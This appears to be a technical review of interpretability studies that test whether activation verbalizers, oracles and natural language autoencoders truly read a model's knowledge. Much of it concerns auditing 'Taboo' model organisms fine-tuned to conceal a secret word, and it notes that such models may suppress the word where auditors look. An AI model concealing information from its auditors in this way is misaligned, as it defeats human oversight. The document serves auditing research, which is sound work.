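Bauer and colleagues tried a similar baseline for activation oracles. They trained a model on the text leading up to each activation instead of on the activation, and it did about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider the result strong evidence. They add that even if further evidence confirmed that the two perform equally well, oracles would still be useful for auditing different models. The baseline can't test that use on ordinary facts, because all the models know them. The test needs a target that knows something the verbalizer doesn't.

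### Invented people

Li and colleagues therefore wrote PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models produced 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, and the researchers fine-tuned target models on these texts. There are three versions:

- In the plain version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
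- PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but deals the attributes out again. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In PersonaQA-Fantasy, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The target then processed a short sentence, such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The verbalizer, which had not trained on any of these people, received the target's activations and had to complete phrases such as "The favorite food of x".

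On the plain version, the trained verbalizer averaged 0.33 over the six attributes, Patchscopes 0.23 and the text-only baseline 0.15. A model can reach these scores by using stereotypes about names. On the Shuffled version, where stereotypes don't help, the verbalizer averaged 0.04, Patchscopes 0.12 and the baseline 0.01. The verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell from 0.72 to 0.03, and in a repeat with Ministral 8B it fell from 1.00 to 0.01. On the Fantasy version, every method scored 0.00 on every attribute.

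The researchers also scored each target's explanations against the facts that the other target had learned. This gives a complete fixed-input comparison, with the same names, the same verbalizer and two targets that hold contradictory facts. For country of origin, the trained verbalizer's answers matched as follows:

| Target fine-tuned on | Answer matches the plain facts | Answer matches the shuffled facts |
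| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain facts | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.94 | 0.03 |

In the right-hand column, the verbalizer scored 0.03 for both targets. If it had been reading the targets' knowledge, it would have scored much higher for the target that had learned the shuffled facts. Teaching the target that Mohammad Aziz is French did not make the verbalizer more likely to say "France". The same holds across all six attributes. The trained verbalizer gave the shuffled fact about 4% of the time for either target, and Patchscopes gave it 12% of the time for the target that had learned it and 11% of the time for the one that hadn't.

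In the left-hand column, the explanations changed with the model, from 0.72 to 0.94, but oddly, the target trained to contradict the stereotypes drew more stereotyped answers. Li and colleagues don't explain this. Someone who checked only whether the explanations changed would have counted this result as a success.

The zeros on the Fantasy version look like the most damaging result, because the target had learned its facts reasonably well. When prompted directly, it got between 50% and 92% of them right, depending on the attribute, while an untrained model got none. But the test is very demanding, because to score at all, the verbalizer would have to produce "Zephyrball", a word it had never encountered, from an activation. It might detect that the person plays some fast ball game and still get no credit.

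### A verbalizer that has learned the facts

The obvious remedy is to teach the verbalizer the vocabulary. Li and colleagues made a larger Fantasy set with 200 people but at most ten values for each attribute. They trained the target on facts about all 200 people and the verbalizer on facts about 160 of them, then gave the verbalizer the usual LatentQA training and tested it on the other 40. The verbalizer's training therefore covered which drinks exist in the fantasy world, but not which drink each of these 40 people prefers.

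They then replaced this informed target with an ordinary Llama 3 that had never trained on the fantasy world, but kept the informed verbalizer. They also trained a linear probe on the informed target's activations.

| Attribute | Trained verbalizer, informed target | Trained verbalizer, ignorant target | Patchscopes, informed target | Patchscopes, ignorant target | Probe, informed target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
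| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The ignorant target has no information about what anyone in the fantasy world drinks, so its activations can't contain the answer. A faithful reader should do well with the informed target and drop towards chance with the ignorant one. Instead, both methods' averages rose slightly with the ignorant target.

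This looks like strong evidence that the verbalizer was using its own knowledge, and Li and colleagues read it that way. They say that a faithful verbalizer would have scored 0 with the ignorant target. Zero is too strict, though. A verbalizer that always answers, and knows that the fantasy world has ten drinks, will sometimes name the right one by accident. Suppose value k is correct for a share pₖ of the people, and the verbalizer guesses it at a rate qₖ whoever the person is. Its accuracy is then

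p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₀q₁₀

With ten equally common values, this comes to 0.10 however the verbalizer guesses. It can be higher if there are fewer values or if some are more common than others. For example, a verbalizer that always names a dish that 30% of the people like will score 0.30. The averages of 0.24 and 0.27 are above the simplest estimate of chance, but they could still come from guessing common values.

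The scores are also imprecise because the test included only 40 people. A single score near 0.25 has a standard error of about 7 points, so differences on individual attributes are weak evidence. If the six attributes are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 4 points. The informed target's average was 3 points lower, so a true advantage of more than about 5 points is unlikely. A good reader could have gained far more than that, because the informed target recalled 78% to 97% of the facts on every attribute except country (20%).

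That calculation assumes that both tests used the same 40 people, which is unclear. For the informed target, the paper specifies held-out people, whom the verbalizer had not learned about. For the ignorant target, it refers to the earlier evaluation setup, but it also describes the names as ones "that M₂ knows but M₁ does not", where M₂ is the verbalizer and M₁ the target. Read literally, that phrase refers to people from the verbalizer's training set.

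If both conditions used the same 40 people, then neither model knew the answers in the ignorant condition, so 0.27 must be the rate for guessing, and the informed target did not raise it. If the people were different, the verbalizer could have scored 0.27 by recovering familiar names and recalling the facts itself, while the 0.24 might include some real reading of the informed target. The experiment would then still show that a verbalizer will confidently attribute facts to a target that has never learned them, but not that it gets nothing from a target that has.

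The probe doesn't settle this. Li and colleagues attribute its score of 0.25 to information in the activations, because the probe has no world knowledge of its own. But a classifier can also score above 0.10 by learning which answers are common. Training the same probe on the ignorant target's activations would have shown how much of the 0.25 came from learning common answers. The probe was also weak, because it had only 160 training examples, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, so its score is a poor guide to how much information was available.

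Patchscopes has a further advantage because it gets 32 attempts at each question. It patches each activation into all 32 layers of the verbalizer in turn, and a question counts as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer. With ten equally common values, four independent guesses have a 34% chance of including the right one, which is close to the scores in the table. Li and colleagues tested whether repeated guessing could explain the scores on the Shuffled people by sampling 32 answers from an ordinary Llama with no activations. This scored 0.19 on both sport and board games, where Patchscopes had scored 0.24 and 0.27, and close to zero on food and drink, as Patchscopes had. Patchscopes scores are also unstable. On the ordinary facts, changing the order in which the computations ran moved the average from 0.38 to 0.49, so a difference between 0.35 and 0.37 is not meaningful.

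### Facts the target knows but isn't using

A more basic problem is that a model can know a fact without representing it at a given moment. The informed target's weights store the fact that Thexyx Wyryx likes Braiseroast, but its activations for "My name is Thexyx Wyryx" may not contain it, because nothing in that sentence calls for a favourite food. If the fact isn't there, even a perfect verbalizer would miss it.

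Another of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that this matters. They reversed the task, giving the target a list of a person's attributes from the Shuffled version, followed by "Their name is". The verbalizer had learned the plain version, so it knew the names but associated them with different attributes. When the target had also learned the plain version, the verbalizer never produced any part of the right name. When the target had learned the Shuffled version, the verbalizer got at least part of the name right 3% of the time when given activations from layer 20, and 14% of the time when given activations from layers 30 and 31.

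Here the text and the verbalizer stayed the same, and the answers changed in the right direction when the target changed. The success is modest, because the verbalizer never got a full name right, and Li and colleagues point out that by the last layers the target is already about to output the first name. A verbalizer with nearly the same weights may just finish that computation, and the logit lens would probably do as well. Still, the name did come from the target. It appeared only when the text included a prompt for it, and in earlier trials without "Their name is", the score was zero.

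Another experiment, with a less clear result, applied Patchscopes to the Shuffled people's names in the first ten layers, using targets and verbalizers that either had or hadn't learned the facts. When the verbalizer hadn't learned them, accuracy was 1% to 3% with a target that hadn't either and 2% to 3% with a target that had. When both models had learned them, accuracy was 19% to 35%. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer supplies the knowledge.

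Confirming that would require pairing a verbalizer that knows the facts with a target that doesn't, which could separate the effects of the two models' knowledge. The results table doesn't include this pair, but the text says it performs the same as a pair in which neither model knows the facts. If so, the facts would come out only when the target knew them too, which would suggest that the verbalizer reads them from the target's activations. However, the table and its caption agree with each other, so the text probably swaps the two models, and in that case the paper gives no result for this pair.

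### Activation oracles on the same test

Karvonen and colleagues used PersonaQA to check whether their activation oracles do more than text inversion. Li and colleagues' data were not public at the time, so Karvonen's team built its own version with guidance from the original researchers. It has 500 texts about each of 100 people. The team used only shuffled attributes, so the vocabulary is ordinary but stereotypes don't help in guessing a person's attributes.

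They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B on these texts and ran them on the same kind of sentence, "My name is" followed by the name. The oracle received the whole sentence's activations from halfway through the target model's layers, along with a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?" As with the Taboo organisms, the oracle had never been trained on activations from the fine-tuned model.

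On the open models, accuracy averaged about 14%, compared with about 5% when an untrained copy of the model took the oracle's place. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Karvonen and colleagues can't say whether the higher score comes from several differences in the oracle's training or from the way Claude had absorbed the facts. The targets' own recall was much higher, above 80% on open questions. But their knowledge was brittle, and they got only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts right, close to chance. On those questions, the oracles for Qwen and Llama did better than the targets.

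Training is the most obvious of several possible explanations for why these oracles succeeded where Li and colleagues' verbalizer averaged 4% on shuffled facts. That verbalizer was trained only on the LatentQA data, a small part of the oracles' training data. When Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B on the LatentQA data alone, it also did poorly on PersonaQA, and adding the other tasks improved it a great deal. This comparison is the best evidence that training made the difference, because the target and the questions stayed the same.

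The measurements differed as well. Li and colleagues averaged over layers 1 to 15, including early layers where the target may not yet have computed much about the person, while the oracles read only the middle layer. Karvonen and colleagues searched the oracle's response for the answer and, for about ten of the values, accepted common alternatives such as "hockey" for "ice hockey", while Li and colleagues required the listed answer within 20 tokens. Some of the targets were also much larger. The 4% and 14% are therefore not directly comparable.

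It is also hard to say how much of the 14% comes from reading rather than guessing. Shuffling breaks the link between names and attributes, so an oracle that recovers the name and guesses from it gains nothing. But shuffling doesn't change how common each value is, so an oracle that answers "football" for everyone will still be right about all the football fans. The untrained model's 5% may underestimate this guessing rate, because training also teaches a model to give a short, plausible answer. The 35% for Claude is much harder to reach by guessing, because many values in this dataset belong to only three to five of the 100 people.

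A fixed-input comparison would provide the missing baseline. The same oracle would answer the same questions from the original model's activations on the same names, and any correct answers would have to be guesses. Karvonen and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their untrained baseline changes the verbalizer but keeps the same target model.

A baseline without activations can change the conclusion. In the blog post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about censored topics without giving it any activations, and its answers were at least as good as those it gave with activations. The PersonaQA oracles had never learned about the invented people, so any correct answers they gave without using the activations would be lucky guesses rather than recall.

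For PersonaQA, one can estimate the guessing rate without generating new explanations by scoring each of the oracle's existing answers against the facts about another randomly chosen person. An oracle that only guesses common values would score about the same as before, while one that reads the target would lose the part of its score that came from reading.

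## One text read through several fine-tuned copies

A single secret word is much easier for a verbalizer to recover than a set of invented biographies, and the clearest fixed-input result so far involves such a word. Torrielli and colleagues got this result in a study designed to find which token positions an auditor should examine when explaining all of them is impractical. Of the 4.7 million explanations they collected, about 27,000 concern Taboo organisms.

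The experiment used the four open models that already had a natural language autoencoder (NLA): Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model was fine-tuned with three separate adapters, which trained it to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", giving twelve fine-tuned copies in total. The NLAs' verbalizers, which write the explanations, had been trained only on the original models, each at a single layer about two thirds of the way up. The copies responded to prompts asking for the secret word, and the verbalizer wrote one explanation for every token of the transcripts.

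There was almost nothing to copy, because the four prompts contain none of the three words and an organism's secret appears in only 3 of the 384 transcripts.

### Counting only the shared tokens

But the organisms' replies contain hints, so recovering a reply could be enough to work out the secret. Torrielli and colleagues therefore made a separate count for the chat template (the formatting tokens that mark who is speaking) and the user's message, which are the same for all three organisms of a model. Attention is causal, so the activations at these positions can't depend on the later reply.

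| Target model | Own word, shared positions | Either of the other two words, shared positions | Own word, all positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% | 14.3% |

Leaving out the replies changes the rate little except for Qwen, where it falls from 19.8% to 12.2%. The hints may have helped the verbalizer there, or the organism may represent its word more strongly while hinting at it, and we can't tell which from these counts.

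The text before a token must be the same across transcripts, as well as the token itself. A marker that closes the reply is identical in every transcript, but its activation depends on the reply before it. If the count for the chat template includes such markers, it wrongly includes a token or two per transcript. These markers can't explain the result, because the user's message alone gives similar rates (21% of its positions for Llama and 24% for Gemma-3-27B).

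The rates also vary by word. Over all positions, they are:

| Target model | "moon" | "ship" | "snow" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.2% | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24.9% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.3% | 19.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.2% | 10.0% | 16.6% |

"Ship" appears least often for three of the four models, but every organism's word appears in at least a tenth of its explanations, so the average doesn't depend on a single word.

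Torrielli and colleagues give one example from Gemma-3-12B, at the thirteenth token of a prompt that demands the secret in a single word. For the moon organism, the explanation describes a quiz with trivia about the moon and predicts a phrase such as "opposite of the sun". For the ship organism, it describes a list of word associations for "ship", and for the snow organism, a word game about snow, ice and weather.

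All three explanations misdescribe the prompt, which contains no trivia or list of associations. An auditor who had only the moon organism would probably dismiss the moon as one of the details that NLAs often invent. The printed excerpts include no statement that the model is hiding a word. Only the comparison with the other two organisms shows that the invented topic comes from the target model.

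### Why text inversion and guessing can't produce the pattern

A verbalizer that only recovered the prompt from the activations, and did so perfectly, would write the same thing for all three organisms. In practice, recovery is imperfect and the adapters disturb the activations, so the text might differ slightly between organisms. But to produce "ship" in the ship organism and "snow" in the snow organism, the disturbance would have to carry information about those words, and that information could only have come from the fine-tuned weights.

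A verbalizer that guessed from its own knowledge would likewise favour the same word for all three organisms. Even if it first recovered the phrase "secret word" and then picked a common noun, nothing would lead it to pick a different noun for each one.

The remaining possibility is coincidence, which is harder to rule out than it would seem from the number of explanations. Each organism has 32 transcripts but only four prompts, so each prompt presumably recurs eight times. The eight explanations at each shared position are then identical, so there are perhaps only an eighth as many distinct observations as explanations.

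To be cautious, we can count organisms and ignore positions. Suppose each adapter pushes the verbalizer towards one of the three words, a different word for each organism, but with no connection to the secrets. All three words would match their organisms one time in six, and this would happen in all four models one time in 6⁴, or 1,296. The true probability is much smaller, since an arbitrary push could lead to any word in the language.

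The word must therefore come from the target model, even if it is only a trace of the fine-tuning.

### The unmodified model as a baseline

Torrielli and colleagues give no rate for the original models, which have no secret. Ideally, a fourth row of explanations for each prompt would show how often the verbalizer writes "moon", "ship" or "snow" when nobody has trained the target to conceal anything.

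The other organisms largely serve this purpose. The highest rate for wrong words is Qwen's 2.8%. Even if all of those mentions were of a single word, such as "moon", the verbalizer would write it at an average of 4.2% of the shared positions in the ship and snow organisms, far below the 12.2% at which it names the correct words.

But the other organisms may understate the guessing rate. Explanations are short, so one that is already about ships is less likely to mention the moon as well. An original model has no secret to take up that space, so "moon" could be more common there. Some indirect evidence suggests that it isn't very common. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the same four verbalizers on twenty organisms per model, including organisms for these three words, and found that the overused words were "book" and "song". However, they were explaining activation differences rather than plain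 activations.

Comparing the organisms with the original model would also show whether the mentions of quizzes and word games are a response to the prompt or an effect of training on Taboo. Comparing the organisms with each other can't settle this, because the mentions appear for all three and all three had the same kind of training.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does include the original model in its comparison, but uses no verbalizer. Its method divides activations into regions and looks for regions that only a fine-tuned model reaches. The researchers collected activations from each of 21 Taboo organisms built on Gemma 2 9B, using 500 transcripts of the game and the two formatting tokens that open each assistant turn. They ran the original model on the same transcripts. For each organism, they kept the regions that contained its activations but none from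 the original model. Then they ranked every token in the vocabulary by how similar its embedding was to the average activation in each region.

For 17 of the 21 organisms, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its top four tokens, and for 12 the word ranked first. Earlier turns of a transcript contain hints, so the text partly reveals the word. However, the original model processed the same hints, and the method discards any region that the original also reaches. One experiment compares organisms on the same prompt, while the other compares each organism with its original.

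### A favourable test

The Taboo organisms are about the easiest case for a fixed-input comparison. The models differ only in their secret word, a common noun, and every training conversation is about that word. The prompts also ask for the word directly, which should make the model more likely to represent it.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* gives some idea of what happens with less help. It trained Qwen3-8B model organisms for five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book) and read them with an activation oracle trained only on the original model. In one condition, every organism processed the same request for a hint followed by the same neutral reply, such as "I understand." This is a second fixed-input comparison, though the oracle received activations from the whole reply instead of a single activation.

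The table gives the secret word's median rank among all the tokens in the vocabulary, measured near the end of the oracle's own computation, for organisms that willingly give hints. A rank of 1 is best.

| What the organism processed | Best-ranked secret | Worst-ranked secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own hints | 1 | 3 |
| The fixed neutral reply | 7 | 5,842 |
| Its own answers to unrelated questions | 1,411 | about 61,700 |

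These ranks understate how well the oracle does. The paper describes its recovery of the words from the fixed reply as strong for these organisms. But the signal depends heavily on the text and the topic. The ranks get much worse without the hints, and worse again when the conversation has nothing to do with a secret. Organisms trained to refuse all questions about their word were harder to read. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour usually won't know which prompt would bring it out, so Torrielli and colleagues' rates are probably optimistic for that situation.

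### Which tokens reveal the word

Even in this favourable test, the explanations at between 75% and 88% of the shared positions don't mention the secret. Torrielli and colleagues describe a typical explanation as having three parts: the kind of document, an interpretation of the nearby text, and a guess at what comes next. At most positions, all three parts are about the local text. An auditor who compared the organisms at one of these positions might reasonably conclude that the verbalizer does only text inversion.

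The secret word often appears in explanations of the user's message, before the organism has written anything, so the model doesn't compute it only while composing a hint. For Llama, the word appears in explanations at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% in the reply. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures are 24% and 28%.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that explanations mentioned the secret word far more often at the token that opens the assistant's turn than anywhere else. It used twenty Qwen3-8B organisms with 100 prompts each. For each prompt, an NLA explained the activation at that token, and Claude Opus 4.8 then got three guesses at the secret from the explanation. When the researchers averaged activations over several neighbouring tokens before explaining them, recovery fell steadily as the window grew, because the other tokens diluted the signal.

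Activation oracles also do better with a single token's activation. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle could identify the secret words of twenty organisms built on Gemma 2 9B, using prompts such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" With the activations of the whole prompt, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It did noticeably better with only the activation at the start of the assistant's turn. A weaker oracle, trained only on questions about system prompts, improved from 4.4% with the full sequence to 21.6% with that one activation.

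Karvonen and colleagues don't report how often the oracle named another organism's word, but the number of organisms limits how much of the 21% could be guessing. Suppose each answer names one word, and the organism has no influence on which. If the oracle names secret i with probability qᵢ, its average accuracy is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + q₂₀) / 20

The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the average can't exceed 5%. An accuracy of 21% is well above that limit, so it must reflect something in the organisms' activations. The earlier methods scored 4%, which is below the limit, so that score alone doesn't show that they read anything from the activations.

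An auditor who can generate only a few explanations can use a token's place in the chat to choose which positions to explain. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple ranker that uses only this information. When it chose eight positions per transcript, about 60% to 64% of the explanations related to the secret, compared with 16% to 30% for random positions. With only one position per transcript, it succeeded 96% of the time for Llama but only 33% of the time for Gemma-3-12B. The researchers trained the ranker on transcripts of organisms with known secrets, and a different kind of secret might show up at other positions.

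### Words that are easier to read from early layers

Torrielli and colleagues list as a limitation that each of their verbalizers read a single layer. The Qwen3-8B experiments suggest that this limitation matters, because the standard NLA was trained only on layer 24 but read six of the twenty secrets (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag) more reliably from an earlier layer.

The six words include all three from Torrielli and colleagues. They studied other models, so the rates for those three words wouldn't necessarily rise at earlier layers, but this would be worth checking.

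Karvonen and colleagues found something similar with oracles trained on several layers. On the secret-keeping tests, activations from halfway through the target model worked better than those from three quarters of the way through. But the oracles did badly on ordinary classification questions when given activations from the first tenth of the layers, so going much earlier isn't a general solution.

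Nobody has shown why the word fades. The later layers may mostly be preparing the next token, which in a Taboo organism's reply is almost never the secret word. The organism may also learn to suppress the word there. If so, a model that hides something well could be hardest to read at the depth where NLAs usually operate.

The obvious remedy is to give the verbalizer activations from more layers. In the study that found the six organisms, another NLA received the activations from layers 8 to 35 at one position, while its reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. It recovered the six words better than the standard NLA and did about as well or better on the study's other tests.

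### When the explanation doesn't change

Suppose an auditor has a copy of Llama that conceals one word, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the word is "moon". She reads one explanation from a random shared position. At the average rates above, the explanation names "moon" about 13.5% of the time if that is the secret word and about 0.14% of the time if it isn't (half of the 0.27% for the two wrong words together). Seeing "moon" named therefore raises her probability from 50% to about 99%, while not seeing it lowers her probability only to about 46%.

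Reading more positions helps, but less than it would if the positions were independent. If the word has faded by the layer the verbalizer reads, every position may give the same misleading result.

The difference can also be present in the right layer but missing from the explanation. On the fixed neutral reply, a linear probe distinguished the five kinds of organism and the original model with 100% accuracy at each of three layers. However, the probe was trained on other activations from the same fine-tuned copies, so it may have detected which copy it was reading rather than the words. Oracles trained on the organisms' own activations give a clearer example. Averaged over the different kinds of prompt, an oracle trained on the original model named the secrets of the most heavily fine-tuned hint-giving organisms 94% of the time, compared with 35% for an oracle trained on an organism with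 the same secret. Probes could still identify the word inside that second oracle, so the information was present but did not reach its answers.

A Taboo word may also be missing from an explanation because the verbalizer hasn't trained long enough to learn to report it. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, recovery of these words kept improving for most of the NLA's training.

An auditor who gets the same explanation for two models can narrow down the reason by comparing the activations directly, which takes far less computation than explaining them. If the activations are the same at that layer and position, no verbalizer could distinguish the models there, and she needs to check other layers or positions. If they differ a lot, the verbalizer has either failed to detect the difference or left it out of the explanation.

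## Whether a verbalizer still works after the model has changed

Explanations of two models can differ because the verbalizer is less accurate on one of them. Suppose a model and its fine-tuned copy represent a user's anger equally strongly. A verbalizer trained on the original model mentions anger in 40% of its explanations of the original and in 15% of its explanations of the copy, because the copy's activations differ from those it was trained on. An auditor who trusted these numbers would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to anger.

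A verbalizer that reads a model's activations poorly is unlikely to produce a model organism's secret word, but it can easily make a claim appear less often in the explanations, or not at all. Comparing how often two models' explanations mention something therefore requires checking that the verbalizer reads both models about equally well.

Training a new verbalizer for every model would take a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors and raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.38 to 0.71. At that rate, twenty organisms would take a month. They also saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they didn't study it carefully. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied this transfer more carefully.

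### Activation shift

To measure how far fine-tuning moves an activation, they first rescale every activation h, which has d entries, to the same length:

N(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

After this step only direction matters. The mean squared error between two activations then depends on the cosine of the angle between them:

MSE(a, b) = ‖N(a) − N(b)‖² / d = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

The activation shift divides this error by a variance:

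shift = MSE(h_ft, h_orig) / σ²

h_ft and h_orig are the fine-tuned and original models' activations at the same token of the same text, and σ² is the variance of the original model's rescaled activations on neutral prompts. If the cosine between h_ft and h_orig is 0.95, the error is 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.10. Dividing that by a variance of 0.5 gives a shift of 0.2.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues describe a shift above 1 as a larger change than the typical difference between neutral prompts. The threshold for that comparison should be 2, because the variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the average squared distance between two random activations is twice the variance. A shift of 1 is still a very large change for a model reading the same sentence.

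In this experiment, FVE uses the same σ², even for the fine-tuned models, so the shift and the share of variance lost in reconstruction (1 − FVE) are in the same unit.

### Transfer to fine-tuned models

The experiment applied the released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for each of four models, without retraining, to twenty Taboo organisms built on the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B, it also included five other fine-tuned models. Three had been trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The fourth, Human-Like-Qwen, had been lightly tuned to change its conversational tone. The fifth, Qwen2.5-Coder, had been pretrained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and then instruction-tuned again.

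Each model processed ten neutral sentences, such as one about a train leaving from platform four, and ten in-domain prompts that target what its fine-tuning taught. For the Taboo organisms, the in-domain prompts demand the secret word. The researchers took activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each prompt and at its end. These are the results for the Taboo organisms:

| Model | Median shift, neutral | Median shift, in-domain | Mean FVE change, neutral | Mean FVE change, in-domain |
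| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

In-domain prompts moved activations three to five times as far as neutral prompts did. Reconstruction barely worsened for Qwen and the two Gemma models, and Gemma's small in-domain losses were not significant for any organism. Every Llama organism, however, lost FVE on both kinds of prompt, with in-domain losses of 0.24 to 0.39.

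Llama's activations moved furthest, which only partly explains why its verbalizer lost the most FVE. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also plotted the change in FVE against the shift for individual activations. FVE fell by 0.28 per unit of shift for Llama and by 0.08 to 0.10 for the Gemma models, and there was no relationship for Qwen. They don't explain why Llama's verbalizer loses more FVE for the same shift.

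The three bad-advice models and Human-Like-Qwen showed no significant change. On Qwen2.5-Coder, reconstruction became so poor that Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider the original NLA unusable. A verbalizer that works on one Qwen2.5 model may therefore not work on another, even if the two share a name and architecture. The amount of further training seems to matter more.

Reconstruction improved for all twenty Qwen organisms, which is odd because the verbalizer wasn't trained on their activations. Taboo training may have made the activations on short prompts more alike, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the explanations were no more informative. FVE wouldn't correct for this, because it divides by the original model's variance. In the experiment by Torrielli and colleagues with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow", Qwen's verbalizer named the right word at shared positions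 less often than the other three verbalizers did, which gives some support to this interpretation. A large fall in FVE is a good warning that a verbalizer has stopped working, but a small rise doesn't show that it explains the fine-tuned model's activations better.

For a light fine-tune, then, it usually makes sense to apply the original model's verbalizer to both models. Measuring the shift first takes little compute, since it only requires running both models on the same text. The auditor should measure it on the text she plans to explain. If she checked the Llama organisms on neutral sentences, she would find a loss of 0.075 and might not expect one four times as large when she asks about the secret.

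### Whether two explanations can show a small change

A verbalizer that works equally well on both models could still be too coarse to show how they differ. This is an inference from the measurements above, not a finding of any of these papers.

The finished NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so converting activations to text and back lost 0.2 to 0.4 of the variance. The released NLAs have similar scores. The developer's model card for Qwen2.5-7B, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives 0.752 on training data, and the one for Gemma-3-27B, kitft's *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, gives 0.763. The hosting company Featherless gives 0.80 for Llama in its listing *kitft/Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av* (2026). Newer training runs haven't scored much higher. An NLA for Qwen3.6-27B levelled off at about 0.78, according to ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*.

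The median shifts on neutral text are only 0.09 to 0.18, so fine-tuning typically changes an activation there by less than the explanation leaves out. If an auditor separately explains the activations from before and after fine-tuning and compares the texts, the change may be part of what both explanations omit.

The comparison isn't exact, because the figures on the model cards are based on the variance of a broad mix of web text and chats, while the shifts are based on the variance of ten plain sentences. The loss on the experiment's own prompts is probably larger, at least for Qwen. Blasi Núñez and colleagues note that even the worst-affected Llama organisms have about the same FVE as the original Qwen model. Those organisms had lost up to 0.39, so their FVE can't be much above 0.6, and Qwen's is therefore well below the 0.752 on its card.

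Still, comparing sizes can't prove that the change is lost, because an activation has thousands of dimensions and the loss may lie in different ones. Suppose a verbalizer loses 0.25 of the variance, spread evenly over 4,000 directions. Each direction then loses about 0.00006, so a shift of 0.10 along a single direction would be about 1,600 times larger and easy to detect. Conversely, if the verbalizer never learned to describe the kind of thing that fine-tuning added, the change would be missing from the explanations however high the FVE.

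The slopes provide some evidence that the explanations do carry part of the change. Let e be the original model's rescaled activation minus its reconstruction, and let δ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the rescaled activation. If the verbalizer wrote the same explanation for both models, the reconstruction would also stay the same, and the error for the fine-tuned model would be e + δ. Its squared length is

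‖e + δ‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖δ‖² + 2 e·δ

If e and δ point in unrelated directions, the last term is close to zero and FVE falls by about the shift. A verbalizer that ignored fine-tuning would lose about one unit of FVE per unit of shift. The steepest observed loss is 0.28 per unit of shift. On in-domain prompts, Gemma-3-27B's organisms had a median shift of 0.516 and a mean FVE loss of 0.045.

However, the last term may not be zero. If fine-tuning moves activations towards vectors that the reconstructor produces anyway, the error shrinks even when the explanation hasn't changed. Something like this probably happened with Qwen, since even a perfect description of the change would only keep FVE steady, not raise it. FVE also doesn't show which part of the change the explanation captured. The explanation might convey that the model is playing a guessing game but omit the word.

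A more direct test would be to turn both explanations back into vectors and check whether each vector is closer to its own model's activation than to the other model's. This would need no new training. If the vectors were closer only half the time, the explanations would contain no usable information about the difference between the activations.

The success with "moon", "ship" and "snow" doesn't contradict the argument, because those prompts asked for the secret. On such prompts, the median shift was 0.26 to 0.72, at least about as large as the reconstruction loss. An auditor who doesn't know what to ask about is more likely to work with shifts of 0.1. She can repeat the comparison over many prompts, or subtract one activation from the other and have the verbalizer explain only the difference.

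### Reading a model from another family

Activations from models of different families usually differ in length and in what each entry means, so a shared verbalizer needs some form of translation. Li and colleagues tried to read Llama 3.1 8B's activations with Ministral 8B. They learned a linear map between the two models' activations for Patchscopes, and trained Ministral directly on Llama's activations for LatentQA. They used activations from layer 15 and the six sets of questions about currencies, athletes and similar facts.

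The trained Ministral verbalizer averaged 0.08 and got none of the currency questions right, while a Llama verbalizer at the same layer averaged 0.61. Patchscopes also averaged 0.08 with Ministral, but it averaged only 0.12 when Llama read its own activations, so its low score with Ministral is weaker evidence about the effect of crossing between model families.

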